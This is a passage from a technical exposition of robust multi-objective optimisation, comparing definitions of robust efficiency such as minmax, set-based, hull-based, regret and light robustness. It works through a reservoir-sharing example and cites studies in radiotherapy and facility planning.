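| X | (8, 8) | (8, 8) |
| Y | (9, 9) | (1, 1) |
| Z | (1, 1) | (9, 9) |

X is nearly the best policy in both models, but Y dominates it in M0 and Z dominates it in M1. X is therefore not even flimsily robust efficient, while Y and Z are, even though either could turn out disastrously. A planner would never choose X if they knew the true model, but probably would otherwise.

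### Every party in every model

Botte and Schöbel (2019), in *Dominance for Multi-Objective Robust Optimization Concepts*, treat each pair of a party and a model as a separate objective, so two parties and two models make four objectives. A policy is multi-scenario efficient if no other policy is at least as good for every party in every model and better for some party in some model.

In the reservoir example, A's list of four values is (6, 6, 3, 3), C's is (5, 5, 4, 4), and S's is (4, 4, 3, 3). A and C both dominate S. No other list is dominated, so A, B, C and D are multi-scenario efficient. X is also multi-scenario efficient, because Y and Z are each worse than X in one of the models.

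If a policy is not multi-scenario efficient, every party can accept the switch to the better policy, whatever they believe about the models. But few policies fail this test, because a rival must be at least as good for every party under every model. With ten parties and 100 models, that means 1,000 comparisons. Botte (2015), in the seminar talk *Multi-scenario Efficiency*, noted that the approach produces many efficient solutions. Multi-scenario efficiency is therefore more useful as a minimum requirement than as a way to choose a policy.

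### Each party's own worst case

The first worst-case definition for several objectives uses the last column of the first table. For each party i, let w_i(π) be the lowest value that policy π gives that party in any model:

w_i(π) = min over M in U of V_i(π, M)

A policy is point-based minmax robust efficient if no other policy's list of lowest values dominates its own. Schmidt, Schöbel and Thom (2018), in *Min-ordering and max-ordering scalarization methods for multi-objective robust optimization*, credit this definition to a 2012 paper by Kuroiwa and Lee. The term "minmax" comes from the research literature, where the objectives are usually costs and planners minimise the maximum cost. The definition turns the uncertain problem into an ordinary multi-objective one. In the reservoir example, C's list is (4, 4), which dominates all the others, so C is the only point-based minmax robust efficient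 policy.

This definition rejects D because D's list is (3, 3), but under D one party always gets 9 when the other gets 3. It combines the farmers' result in M0 with the town's result in M1 as though both models could be true at once.

Bokrantz and Fredriksson raise this objection for proton therapy planning in prostate cancer. One objective covers the dose to the tumour and another the dose to the rectum and other tissue. The uncertainty is the patient's position relative to the beam, with 27 scenarios made up of the planned position and shifts of 1 cm along one, two or three axes. One shift may be worst for the tumour and another worst for the rectum, but the patient can be in only one position at a time. They find that guarding against both shifts together makes the plan worse under errors that can happen, in order to protect against a combination that cannot. Eichfelder and Quintana (2022)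 make the same criticism in *Set-based Robust Optimization of Uncertain Multiobjective Problems via Epigraphical Reformulations*, arguing that a definition may give solutions too conservative to use if it ignores that the objectives depend on the same uncertain parameters.

This objection is stronger when the parties can compensate each other. The list (3, 3) correctly shows what each party can count on under D, although it is wrong as a prediction of what will happen. Farmers who want to be sure of at least 4 are not helped by the town getting 9 in the model where they get 3. Without compensation, C is better for both parties if they are cautious. If the values are sums of money and the parties can arrange payments in advance, the case for C fails. D yields a total of 12 in both models, while C yields 10 in M0 and 8 in M1. Under D, the town could promise the farmers 3 if M0 turns out to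 be true, and the farmers could promise the town 3 if M1 does. Each party would then get 6 in either model.

A separate flaw is that the definition treats two policies with the same lowest values as equal, however much one of them gains elsewhere. If C were not available, A, D and S would all have lowest values (3, 3), and all three would be point-based minmax robust efficient. But S is never better than A for either party, and it is worse for both in M0.

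### Comparing whole sets of outcomes

Ehrgott, Ide and Schöbel (2014), in *Minmax robustness for multi-objective optimization problems*, proposed a definition that does not combine outcomes from different models into one list. Let v(π, M) be the list of values of policy π in model M. Say that a rival π′ set-beats π if:

for every M in U there is some M′ in U such that v(π′, M) dominates v(π, M′)

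A policy is set-based minmax robust efficient if no rival set-beats it. A rival set-beats a policy if each of the rival's possible outcomes dominates some possible outcome of the policy. This is a worst-case criterion because a policy's bad outcomes are the easiest to dominate. For instance, A's outcome (6, 6) doesn't affect whether a rival set-beats A, since any outcome that dominates (6, 6) also dominates A's other outcome, (3, 3).

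C set-beats A and S, because (5, 5) and (4, 4) both dominate (3, 3). C does not set-beat D, since neither (5, 5) nor (4, 4) dominates (3, 9) or (9, 3). D does not set-beat C either, because (3, 9) leaves the farmers with less than C ever does. Nothing else set-beats C or D, so both are set-based minmax robust efficient, although D is not efficient under the point-based definition.

But it rejects B, which is efficient in both models. D set-beats B because D's outcome in M0, (3, 9), dominates B's outcome in M1, (2, 6), and D's outcome in M1, (9, 3), dominates B's outcome in M0, (7, 3). Both comparisons pair outcomes from different models. D doesn't dominate B within either model, because switching from B to D would make the farmers lose 4 if M0 is true and the town lose 3 if M1 is true.

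The reason is the order of "for every" and "there is" in the definition, which allows M′ to differ from M. Schmidt and colleagues characterise the set-based definition in this form. If M′ had to equal M, a rival would have to dominate the policy in every model, and D does not dominate B in every model.

Whether rejecting B makes sense depends on what the parties know. Suppose they have to choose now and have no idea which model is true. The farmers could get 7 or 2 under B and 9 or 3 under D. The town could get 3 or 6 under B and 3 or 9 under D. D gives both parties a better range, so they might happily agree to it. But if each party has a view about which model is likely, comparing ranges is no longer enough. Farmers who are confident that M0 is right will expect 7 under B and 3 under D, and will refuse the switch. Rejecting B also doesn't show whether some policy dominates it in reality.

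### Allowing averages of outcomes

Bokrantz and Fredriksson proposed a stricter version in the same paper. They replace the set of a policy's outcomes with its convex hull, which consists of the outcomes and all their weighted averages. A rival hull-beats a policy if each of the rival's outcomes dominates some point in the policy's hull. A policy is hull-based minmax robust efficient if no rival hull-beats it. They showed that this definition is equivalent to the set-based one with the models in U replaced by all the probability distributions over them, and outcomes replaced by expected outcomes.

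In the reservoir example, D's hull is the line segment from (3, 9) to (9, 3). The coordinates of each point on it add up to 12, and no other policy has an outcome that dominates any of these points. No policy hull-beats C either. D set-beats B, so it also hull-beats B. The hull-based definition therefore accepts C and D, as the set-based one does.

The two come apart in an example from Schmidt and colleagues. They use costs. If each cost is subtracted from 5, so that higher is better, their three solutions have these values in two scenarios:

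| Solution | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| x₂ | (4.5, 1) | (1, 4.5) |
| x₃ | (4, 2) | (2, 4) |

All three are set-based minmax robust efficient, because (3.5, 3.5) dominates none of the other outcomes. But the midpoint of x₂'s two outcomes is (2.75, 2.75), and the midpoint of x₃'s is (3, 3). The point (3.5, 3.5) dominates both midpoints, so x₁ hull-beats x₂ and x₃. Only x₁ is hull-based minmax robust efficient, and it is also the only one that is point-based minmax robust efficient.

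If both parties think the scenarios are equally likely, both prefer x₁ to x₂, since each expects 3.5 instead of 2.75. The hull-based definition rejects x₂ because x₁ dominates it under at least one shared belief, even though the first party would prefer x₂ if it were sure that scenario 1 is true. Parties who think some shared beliefs are absurd may therefore prefer the set-based definition.

### Best cases, regret and second chances

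The set-based definition looks at worst cases because a rival needs only to dominate a policy's bad outcomes. *The relationship between multi-objective robustness concepts and set-valued optimization* (Ide, Köbis and colleagues, 2014) connects this definition with several ways of comparing sets, including one that looks at best cases. In the best-case order, a rival beats a policy if each of the policy's outcomes is dominated by some outcome of the rival. A's (6, 6) dominates both outcomes of C and both of S, and D beats B again, so only A and D survive. This order would suit parties who care mainly about how well things could go.

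Ide and colleagues also describe an order that eliminates a policy only if a rival beats it in both the worst and best cases. It eliminates only B and S, leaving A, C and D. A planner could use it to remove clearly poor policies before deciding how cautious to be. If beating a policy in either case were enough to eliminate it, only D would remain.

Another possibility is to judge policies by regret. A party's regret in a given model is the most any policy would give that party minus what the chosen policy gives it, so lower is better. In M0, the farmers can get at most 7 and the town at most 9. In M1, the figures are 9 and 6. The table shows each party's regret in each model and its largest regret, with the farmers first.

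| Policy | Regret in M0 | Regret in M1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| B | (0, 6) | (7, 0) | (7, 6) |
| C | (2, 4) | (5, 2) | (5, 4) |
| D | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) |
| S | (3, 5) | (6, 3) | (6, 5) |

D's largest regrets dominate those of every other policy, so D is the only regret robust efficient policy. The point-based definition, which uses values instead of regrets, accepts only C. *Robust Multi-Objective Optimization* (Chlumsky-Harttmann, 2024, doctoral thesis) covers regret robust efficiency, the three minmax definitions, and set-based and hull-based versions of regret. Those regret versions also accept only D in this example.

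Light robustness is a compromise between the nominal model and the worst case. Fischetti and Monaci introduced it for a single objective in 2009. With several parties, the planner starts from a policy that is efficient in the nominal model and sets a tolerance, the most that each party may lose relative to that policy if the nominal model is right. Among the policies within the tolerance, the planner keeps those that are set-based minmax robust efficient. A policy is lightly robust efficient if the planner keeps it for at least one starting policy. For the reservoir, with M0 as the nominal model, a tolerance of 0 gives A, B and D, the policies that are efficient in M0. A tolerance of 1 adds C. At 2, A drops out because C set-beats it and, for each starting policy, C is within the tolerance whenever A is. From 4 upwards only C and D remain, as in the set-based definition. Choosing the tolerance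 therefore means deciding how much to trust M0, and the parties would have to agree on it.

All of these definitions assume that the parties choose once and keep the policy. *Recovery-to-Efficiency* (Talbi and Todosijević, 2020) considers parties who will learn the true model and can then change course. It seeks a solution that can be changed into an efficient one at low cost, whichever model turns out to be true. The planner must supply the cost of changing any solution into any other. For a fixed set of weights on the objectives, the method finds the best solution under each model, then chooses the solution that minimizes the largest cost of changing to any of them.

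With weights (0.6, 0.4), the best policy is A in M0 and D in M1. Suppose it would cost 3 to change A into D or D into A, but only 1 to change C into either. C would then be recommended because its largest cost is 1, compared with 3 for A or D. The largest cost doesn't measure how well the parties do under C before they learn which model is true.

### What follows from what

The verdicts on the reservoir example, where light robustness is left out because it depends on the tolerance, are:

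| Definition | Policies it accepts |
|---|---|
| Efficient in the nominal model M0 | A, B, D |
| Flimsily robust efficient | A, B, C, D |
| Highly robust efficient | B, D |
| Multi-scenario efficient | A, B, C, D |
| Point-based minmax robust efficient | C |
| Set-based minmax robust efficient | C, D |
| Hull-based minmax robust efficient | C, D |
| Efficient in the best-case order | A, D |
| Regret robust efficient | D |

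Some of these relationships hold in every problem. A highly robust efficient policy is efficient in every model, so it is also flimsily robust efficient, which requires efficiency in at least one. It is also multi-scenario efficient, because any policy that was at least as good for every party in every model, and better for one party in one model, would dominate it in that model. Bokrantz and Fredriksson proved that a hull-based minmax robust efficient policy is also set-based minmax robust efficient, because any policy that set-beats it also hull-beats it.

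A proof of efficiency in every model does not establish worst-case efficiency, since B is highly robust efficient but fails all three minmax definitions. A proof of worst-case efficiency also does not establish efficiency in any particular model. C passes all three minmax definitions but is not highly robust efficient, because A dominates it in M0, and X passes all three without being efficient in any model.

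*Characterization of Highly Robust Solutions in Multi-Objective Programming in Banach Spaces* (2025) contains a theorem that every highly robust efficient solution is also set-based and worst-case robust efficient, but B shows that this implication needs a further condition. Separate uncertainty for each party is sufficient, as explained below.

Because of ties, a point-based minmax robust efficient policy may not be set-based minmax robust efficient, even though the point-based definition is usually harder to satisfy. For example, without C, the point-based definition accepts A, D and S, but D set-beats both A and S. Schmidt and colleagues note that point-based efficiency does imply set-based efficiency for the weak versions of the two definitions, in which a rival has to be strictly better for every party in each comparison. The implication also holds for the strict versions, in which a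 tie is enough for a rival to win.

Flimsily robust efficiency and the three minmax definitions have a weakness when policies tie in one model. Suppose A and S are the only policies, S is worse than A for both parties in M0, and the two are equal in M1. S is still flimsily robust efficient, because nothing dominates it in M1. It also passes the point-based, set-based and hull-based tests, because A's outcome of (3, 3) in M1 equals S's worst outcome and does not dominate it. Choosing S over A would be foolish, and the other five definitions in the table above all rule S out.

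Botte and Schöbel's results offer a way around this. They studied several definitions of robust efficiency, including flimsily and highly robust efficiency and several minmax versions, and proved that every strictly robust efficient solution under each definition is also multi-scenario efficient. They also proved that, under a compactness condition, the multi-scenario efficient solutions include a robust efficient solution for each definition. When there are finitely many policies, the second result has a simple explanation. If policy S meets a definition and policy A is at least as good as S for every party in every model, then A meets it too, since any rival that beat A would also beat S. The planner can therefore keep moving to better policies until none is left, and each will still meet the definition. Botte and Schöbel call the final policy Pareto robust efficient. A planner who uses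 a minmax definition has good reason to require this as well.

### When the definitions agree

If U contains a single model, flimsily robust, highly robust, multi-scenario and all three kinds of minmax robust efficiency are the same as ordinary efficiency.

With only one party, the three minmax definitions agree and select the policy with the best worst case, which is C for the farmers. The other definitions still differ. For the farmers alone, B and D are flimsily robust efficient, no policy is highly robust efficient, and A, B, C and D are all multi-scenario efficient.

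The minmax definitions also agree when the uncertainty is separate for each party. This means that one set of unknowns affects only the farmers, another affects only the town, and any combination of the two is possible. The farmers' unknown might be the price of rice and the town's might be its future population. To see the effect, suppose the farmers' values could come from M0 and the town's from M1, or the other way round. U then has four models, two of them new:

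| Policy | Farmers as in M0, town as in M1 | Farmers as in M1, town as in M0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 3) | (3, 6) |
| B | (7, 6) | (2, 3) |
| C | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| D | (3, 3) | (9, 9) |
| S | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |

D can now actually give (3, 3), so the objection to the point-based definition no longer applies. C set-beats D because every outcome of C dominates (3, 3). C also set-beats A, B and S, so it is the only policy that any of the three minmax definitions accepts.

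This happens because, with separate uncertainty, each policy has one model in which every party does as badly as it can under that policy. Any outcome that dominates some outcome of the policy, or an average of its outcomes, therefore also dominates this worst one. So all three definitions amount to comparing the policies' worst outcomes. The point-based definition accepted only C even before the two models were added, because it always assumes that the parties' unknowns can combine freely.

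With separate uncertainty, highly robust efficiency does imply minmax robust efficiency. Suppose a rival set-beats a policy, and consider the model that is worst for every party under that policy. The rival's outcome in this model dominates some outcome of the policy, so it also dominates the policy's worst outcome, which occurs in this same model. The policy is therefore not highly robust efficient. This result doesn't help in the four-model example, because B dominates every other policy in one of the new models and D does so in the other, so no policy is highly robust efficient any more.

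Reservoirs probably do not have separate uncertainty, since a dry year hurts the farmers and the town together. But Bokrantz and Fredriksson show that set-based and hull-based efficiency also agree if the values are linear in the uncertain parameters and the set of possible parameters is convex, meaning it includes everything between any two of its members. Uncertain rewards satisfy the first condition, because a policy's value is a linear function of the rewards. Uncertain transition probabilities generally do not, because an early change in the water level affects the value of everything that follows.

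### Which definition researchers use now

Recent work has not settled on a new definition. *A Quasi-Newton Method to Solve Uncertain Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) uses the set-based definition of Ehrgott and colleagues for problems with finitely many scenarios and calls the solutions robust efficient, the name Bokrantz and Fredriksson also use. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) notes that most work in the field has defined robust optima by ordering the solutions. It bases its own concepts on scalarisation instead and leaves the decision maker to define what a robust version of the best outcome should mean.

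The phrase "robust efficient" is therefore not enough for a certificate. Policy C can be correctly certified as set-based minmax robust efficient but not as efficient in every model, and the reverse is true of B. Parties who receive a certificate need to know which definition it uses and which models are in U.

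## What does worst-case efficiency promise, and what does it give up?

Suppose the parties choose C because it is the only point-based minmax robust efficient policy, and the true model is in U. Then each party will get at least 4, and no other available policy has a better list of lowest values.

The first claim holds in reality if U contains the true model, because a party's lowest value is a minimum over U and the true model cannot give that party less. This floor applies to the expected total, so an unlucky run of dry months could still leave the farmers with less than 4.

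The second claim also remains true, but another policy can still dominate C in the true model. If M0 is true, A does so by giving each party 6 instead of 5. The gain the parties miss this way can be arbitrarily large. For example, if one policy is worth (4, 4) in both models and a rival is worth (100, 100) in M0 and (3.9, 3.9) in M1, the first is the only minmax robust efficient policy, and its Pareto gap in M0 is 96.

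Checking the floor requires evaluating only C, but checking the second claim requires comparing C with every other policy. If the parties may randomise, the second claim fails because the earlier lottery between B and D beats C in both models, giving each party 5.4 in M0 and 4.8 in M1. The floor still holds, since C gives each party at least 4 whether or not they can randomise.

Worst-case efficiency limits which improvements the parties can miss. If a policy dominates C in the true model, it must either have a lower floor than C for at least one party or have exactly the same floors, since otherwise its floors would dominate C's. A has lower floors than C, so parties who miss out on A's 6 get higher floors in return. If the missed policy has the same floors as C, they give up the improvement without gaining any protection.

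### Policies with the same worst case

The minmax definitions do not always distinguish between policies with the same floors, as with A and S earlier. The same thing happens if the reservoir example also has a policy E worth (8, 8) in M0 and (4, 4) in M1. C and E both pass all three minmax tests, even though E is never worse than C for either party and gives each party 3 more in M0.

This problem also exists with a single objective. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, argued that classical robust optimisation can produce wasteful solutions because it optimises only the worst case. They call a solution Pareto robustly optimal if it has the best possible worst case and no other solution is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. Botte and Schöbel's Pareto robust efficiency, which E satisfies but C does not, is the counterpart for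 several parties.

For linear problems, the remedy has two steps. The planner first finds the best achievable worst-case value. Then, among the solutions that achieve it, the planner picks the one with the highest value in a single scenario from the relative interior of the uncertainty set. The relative interior is the set without its edges, so for a line segment it is every point except the two ends.

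To see why this works, let x be the solution returned by the second step and q the scenario used there, and suppose that some x′ is at least as good as x in every scenario and better in scenario p. Then x′ also has the best worst-case value, so it was a candidate in the second step. Because q is not on an edge of the scenario set, the line from p through q continues past q to another scenario r in the set, which makes q a weighted average of p and r. Values are linear in the scenario, and x′ is better at p and no worse at r, so x′ is better at q. This contradicts the choice of x as the candidate with the best value at q.

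If M0 and M1 differ only in their rewards, the model halfway between them is in the relative interior of the segment that joins them. In that model, C is worth (4.5, 4.5) and E is worth (6, 6), so the second step picks E. Using M1 instead would leave C and E tied.

A variant starts from the planner's existing solution and looks for the change that improves it most in the chosen scenario without making it worse in any scenario. If the largest improvement is zero, the solution was already Pareto robustly optimal, so the same calculation can verify or repair a solution. Iancu and Trichakis note that these extra problems are no more complex than the original robust problem. In experiments on portfolios, inventories and project management, they found that Pareto robustly optimal solutions could perform significantly better than classical robust solutions.

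*Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization* extends the theory to nonlinear problems in which the payoff is still linear in the uncertain parameter. This covers a reservoir with uncertain rewards. If the chance of rain is uncertain, the step from p and r to q fails, because a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities. With finitely many models, the planner can instead take the policies with the best worst case and pick the one with the highest sum of values over all the models. Any policy that was never worse and sometimes better would have a higher sum.

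Grand-Clément applies this argument to several MDPs. Each policy has a list of returns, one per MDP, and the planner maximises the smallest. He proves that every optimal policy is weakly efficient with respect to these lists and that at least one is efficient. In his example, a policy with returns (1, 1) is optimal although another has (1, 2). The rule also never selects an efficient policy with returns (1/2, 4), because its smallest return is below 1. Choosing the optimal policy with the largest sum of returns fixes the first problem but not the second, because the planner still maximises the minimum first.

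### Decisions that can wait

So far the parties have committed to one policy before learning anything. Suppose the engineers can find out which model is true before anyone commits, and that E is no longer available. The rule "A if M0 is true, C if M1 is true" then gives (6, 6) in M0 and (4, 4) in M1. It has the same floors as C and is better in M0.

Some decisions usually have to come before the information arrives, while others can wait. In *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy*, ten Eikelder, Ajdari and colleagues (2021) planned radiotherapy using blood tests and scans taken during treatment. They found several plans that were equally good in the worst case but differed in other scenarios. To choose among them, they extended Pareto robust optimality to two-stage problems. A first decision and a rule for the second are together Pareto adaptive robustly optimal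 if they have the best worst case and no other pair is at least as good in every scenario and better in one.

Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*, use a small example to show why the original definition is not enough. A tumour has two parts, and each needs a total dose somewhere between 50 and 60 units. Doctors learn the exact requirements only halfway through treatment, so they give one dose before they know them and one after. Each dose is between 20 and 40 units and reaches both parts of the tumour in full. Healthy tissue absorbs a fixed fraction of the total, so lower totals are better.

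In the worst case the total must be 60. If the second dose is fixed in advance, any two doses that add up to 60 achieve this. All of these plans deliver 60 in every scenario, so none is better than another, and every first dose from 20 to 40 is Pareto robustly optimal. But doctors who can adjust the second dose should prefer a small first dose, as these totals show:

| Doses needed | First dose 25, second adjusted | First dose 35, second adjusted | First dose 35, second fixed at 25 |
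|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

After a first dose of 35, the total cannot be less than 55, because the second dose must be at least 20. First doses of 30 or less are never worse and sometimes better, and they are the Pareto adaptive robustly optimal first doses. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that such a first decision exists for every two-stage linear problem of this general type if the set of possible first decisions is closed and bounded. The best rule for the second stage may have to be piecewise linear, like the one in the example, which raises the second dose only when 20 is too little.

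They measured the benefit on 250 randomly generated problems. In each, a company decides which of 40 possible facilities to open and then, once it knows the demand of its 20 customers, how to supply them at the lowest cost. Each customer needs between 8 and 12 units, and total demand is at most 200. They compared the first worst-case optimal plan their method found with the plan it reached after searching for improvements outside the worst case. In 31% of the problems, the two plans opened different facilities, typically differing on four of the 40 sites. The table shows how much cheaper the second plan was in those problems.

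| Demand scenario | Median saving | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Where the two plans differ most | 1.52% | 0.21% to 4.51% |
| Nominal (10 units per customer) | 0.54% | −1.14% to 2.15% |
| Average of ten random scenarios | 0.57% | −0.78% to 2.03% |

The savings are small, and a few are negative because an undominated plan need not beat every other plan in every scenario. The search added an average of 78 seconds to the 251 seconds needed for the first plan, so even a small saving on a real facility would probably justify the extra time.

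The savings were larger against a Pareto robustly optimal plan whose shipments could respond to demand only linearly. In the first scenario of the table, the median saving was 11.5%. It fell to 1.84% when the company could choose the best shipments for the same facilities, so most of the saving came from the linear rule. However, some of these rival plans may not have been Pareto robustly optimal. The paper builds them by optimising for nominal demand, which it treats as part of the relative interior of the set. But nominal demand is 10 units for each of 20 customers, which adds up to the maximum of 200, so it lies on the edge of the set and the proof does not apply.

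The same division works with several objectives. *Pareto-optimal treatment of uncertainties in model-based process design and operation* (2025) presents a method for designing chemical processes that guards against each objective's own worst scenario only for the decisions engineers must fix in advance. The other decisions can change with the scenario.

### Limiting the loss in the nominal model

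Light robustness limits how much the parties lose by being cautious if M0 is right. Suppose they have settled on A and set a tolerance of 1, so a policy must give each of them at least 5 in M0. Only A and C meet this requirement, and C's floors of (4, 4) dominate A's (3, 3), so C is the lightly robust choice. With any tolerance below 1, the parties keep A.

Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas (2021), in *The price of multiobjective robustness*, studied light robustness with the point-based definition. They proved that for every policy chosen at a smaller tolerance, any larger tolerance allows one whose floors are at least as high for every party. In the nominal model, no party loses more than the tolerance relative to the starting policy.

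One of their examples shows how much floors can rise. They use costs, and after subtracting each cost from 10, so that higher is better, the values are:

| Solution | Nominal scenario | Other scenario | Chosen at tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (7, 7) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₂ | (6.5, 6) | (2, 2) | 1 |
| x₃ | (5, 6.5) | (4, 4) | 2 |

The parties raise their floors from 0 to 4 by accepting a nominal loss of at most 2. As the tolerance grows, the second party's nominal value falls from 7 to 6 and then rises to 6.5, so a larger tolerance does not always mean a larger loss for everyone.

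### Measuring what robustness costs

Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas also define a price and a gain of robustness for any policy that is efficient in the nominal model. They find the minmax robust efficient policy whose nominal values are closest to it, where the distance is the largest difference for any party. That distance is the price. The gain is the largest difference between the two policies' floors. In the reservoir example, C is the only minmax robust efficient policy under the point-based definition, so the comparison is always with C:

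| Switch | Change in M0 (farmers, town) | Price | Change in floors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | (−1, −1) | 1 | (+1, +1) | 1 |
| B to C | (−2, +2) | 2 | (+2, +1) | 2 |
| D to C | (+2, −4) | 4 | (+1, +1) | 1 |

They suggest that decision makers start from the nominal policy they like best and keep it if switching to a robust policy would lose a lot in the nominal model or raise the floors only a little. On that advice, parties who favour D should keep it, since switching would lose the town 4 in M0 and raise each floor by only 1. If the loss is too large but some protection is still worth having, decision makers can apply light robustness with a tolerance below that loss.

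Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas calculated the price and gain of robustness for three nominal policies in a numerical example with two decision variables and three scenarios. The prices were 2, 1.5 and 0, and the gains were 2, 1 and 0. The third policy had a price of zero because it was already minmax robust efficient. For the other two, they thought the gain was rather low for the price, and expected all but very cautious decision makers to keep the nominal policy or use a small tolerance. Because the example was constructed, it shows that the price can be zero or substantial, but not which is typical.

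The price can also overstate the loss when there are several parties, because the distance counts gains as well as losses. Suppose the nominal values are 7 for the farmers and 3 for the town, and the closest robust policy gives them 6 and 8. The price is 5, which is the town's gain, although the only loss is the farmers' 1. The paper claims that a light robustness tolerance admits a minmax robust efficient policy exactly when it is at least the price. A tolerance equal to the price is always enough, but in this example 1 is enough. It would be better to count only the losses.

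Planners can also set the trade-off by choosing the size of U. If U contains only M0, the parties can choose A, and adding M1 leads them to C. With a continuous set they would have to pick a size, and in practice they often solve the problem many times with different sizes and compare the results. *Approximating Multiple Robust Optimization Solutions in One Pass via Proximal Point Methods* (2024) describes a way to approximate all of these solutions together with about twice the computation needed to find one.

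### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

Worst-case reasoning needs no probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody can say how likely M1 is or when the parties would never agree on a number. C's floor of 4 holds for any probabilities on M0 and M1, because an average of values that are all at least 4 is at least 4. The floor is especially useful if falling below a certain level causes harm. For example, if the farmers go bankrupt below 3.5, C is the only one of the original five policies that rules out bankruptcy.

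Without such a threshold, the case for C is weaker. A is better than C by 1 for each party in M0 and worse by 1 in M1, so A has the higher expected value whenever M0 is more likely than M1. If the parties are 99% sure of M0, choosing C lowers each party's expected value by 0.98. They may have good reasons to accept that loss, but the definition would select C even if they were 99.99% sure of M0, as long as M1 stays in U.

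*A biobjective approach to robustness based on location planning* (2016) warns that one very bad scenario can lead planners to neglect all the others. Suppose the engineers add a severe drought to U, in which the status quo S is worth (1.1, 1.1) and A, B, C and D are each worth (1, 1). S then has the best floors and is the only policy that passes any of the three minmax tests. By choosing S over C, each party would give up 1 in both M0 and M1 to gain 0.1 in a drought. Light robustness rules out S if the parties start from A with a tolerance of 1, because S is worth only (4, 4) in M0. A and C then tie with floors of (1, 1), and neither is at least as good as the other in every model, so the parties have to choose between them on other grounds.

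A cautious choice can give up just as much when many things are uncertain at once. *Introduction to Robust Optimization* (Iancu, 2024) presents an example by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski in which an investor divides a dollar between cash, which returns 5% a year, and 199 risky assets. The risky assets' average returns range from about 5% to 35%, and each return can differ from its average by up to about 5 to 65 percentage points, depending on the asset. The investor wants to maximize the final amount they can count on with at least 99.5% probability.

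If U allows every asset to do as badly as possible in the same year, all of them lose money, so the investor holds only cash and ends the year with 1.05. A second set still allows any single asset to reach its worst return, but limits the total deviation to the equivalent of about 46 of the 199 assets reaching their extremes together. This raises the guaranteed amount to 1.10. A third set, which limits the sum of the squared deviations, raises it to 1.12. With the second and third sets, the risk of ending below the guaranteed amount is at most 0.5%.

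The smaller sets are this safe only if the returns are independent and the investor knows their averages, so the improvement depends on the kind of probabilistic knowledge that worst-case reasoning was meant to avoid. Assuming independence would be harder to justify for the reservoir, because one dry year affects every canal and water user at once.

How much caution makes sense also depends on whether the plan can be changed later. Ten Eikelder and colleagues compared their robust adaptive plans with simpler ones on data from lung cancer patients. When the measurements taken during treatment were exact, the plans could be adjusted enough afterwards that they didn't need to account for both uncertainty and adjustment from the start. When the measurements were inexact, accounting for both from the start helped most if it was very important to keep the dose to healthy organs within its limits.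 If small violations were acceptable, a plan that assumed the nominal model and was recalculated after the measurements did well and could outperform the robust one. Similarly, if the parties can review the releases every year and a bad year does no lasting harm, starting with A may serve them better than committing to C, but a review would come too late if a single bad year would bankrupt the farms.

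## How are robustly efficient policies computed and certified?

With one world model, the weights (0.6, 0.4) proved A efficient because A had the highest weighted score. With several models, the planner can compute each policy's weighted score in every model and rank the policies by their lowest scores. The table shows the results for the reservoir under two sets of weights, with the farmers' weight listed first.

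| Policy | (0.5, 0.5): M0 | M1 | Lowest | (0.9, 0.1): M0 | M1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Policy D ranks first with equal weights, and policy C ranks first when the farmers' weight is 0.9. C and D are also the two set-based minmax robust efficient policies.

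### What a worst-case score proves

Bokrantz and Fredriksson proved that a policy that comes first in such a ranking is set-based efficient if the score is strongly increasing, meaning it rises whenever some party gains and no party loses. Weighted sums with positive weights have this property.

The theorem holds because a rival that set-beat the top-ranked policy would have ranked above it. Each of the rival's outcomes would dominate some outcome of the policy, so it would score higher than that outcome and therefore higher than the policy's lowest score. The rival's lowest score would then be higher than the policy's, which contradicts the policy being ranked first.

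A second theorem gives hull-based efficiency if the score is also concave, meaning that the score of an average of two outcomes is at least the average of their scores. Weighted sums are concave, so the table proves that C and D are hull-based efficient too. (The paper minimises costs, so its scores are convex where these are concave.)

Positive weights can therefore still serve as a certificate, but the checker also needs an upper bound on every rival's lowest score. A rival's lowest score is at most its score in any one model, so one well-chosen model may be enough to provide the bound. For D with equal weights, M1 is enough, because every other policy scores at most 4 there and D scores at least 6 in every model.

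The converse theorem is weaker. A strictly increasing score has to rise only when every party gains. One example is the value of the worse-off party, which stays at 2 when the parties move from (2, 7) to (2, 8). Bokrantz and Fredriksson proved that every set-based efficient policy π comes first under some strictly increasing score, and they constructed one. With higher values better, it is:

score(y) = max over M in U of min over i of [ y_i − V_i(π, M) ]

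The score of a list y is the largest margin by which y beats one of π's outcomes for every party at once. The lowest score of π is 0. A rival's lowest score can be above 0 only if each of its outcomes is strictly better for every party than some outcome of π, in which case the rival set-beats π. If π is D, the lowest scores are 0 for D, −3 for B, −5 for C, and −6 for A and S.

This score is not much use as a certificate because it contains π's outcomes in every model. Checking that π ranks first therefore means comparing each outcome of each rival with all of π's outcomes, which the definition already required.

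### Efficient policies that weights cannot find

Planners usually work with concave scores, because maximising a concave function over a convex set is a much easier computation than maximising an arbitrary one. Bokrantz and Fredriksson showed that this habit hides some set-based efficient solutions. In their example, the planner picks a number x between 0 and 1, and the outcomes in three scenarios change in proportion to x. If each cost is subtracted from 5, so that higher is better, the two extreme choices have these values:

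| Choice | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | (4, 1) | (4, 4) | (1, 4) |
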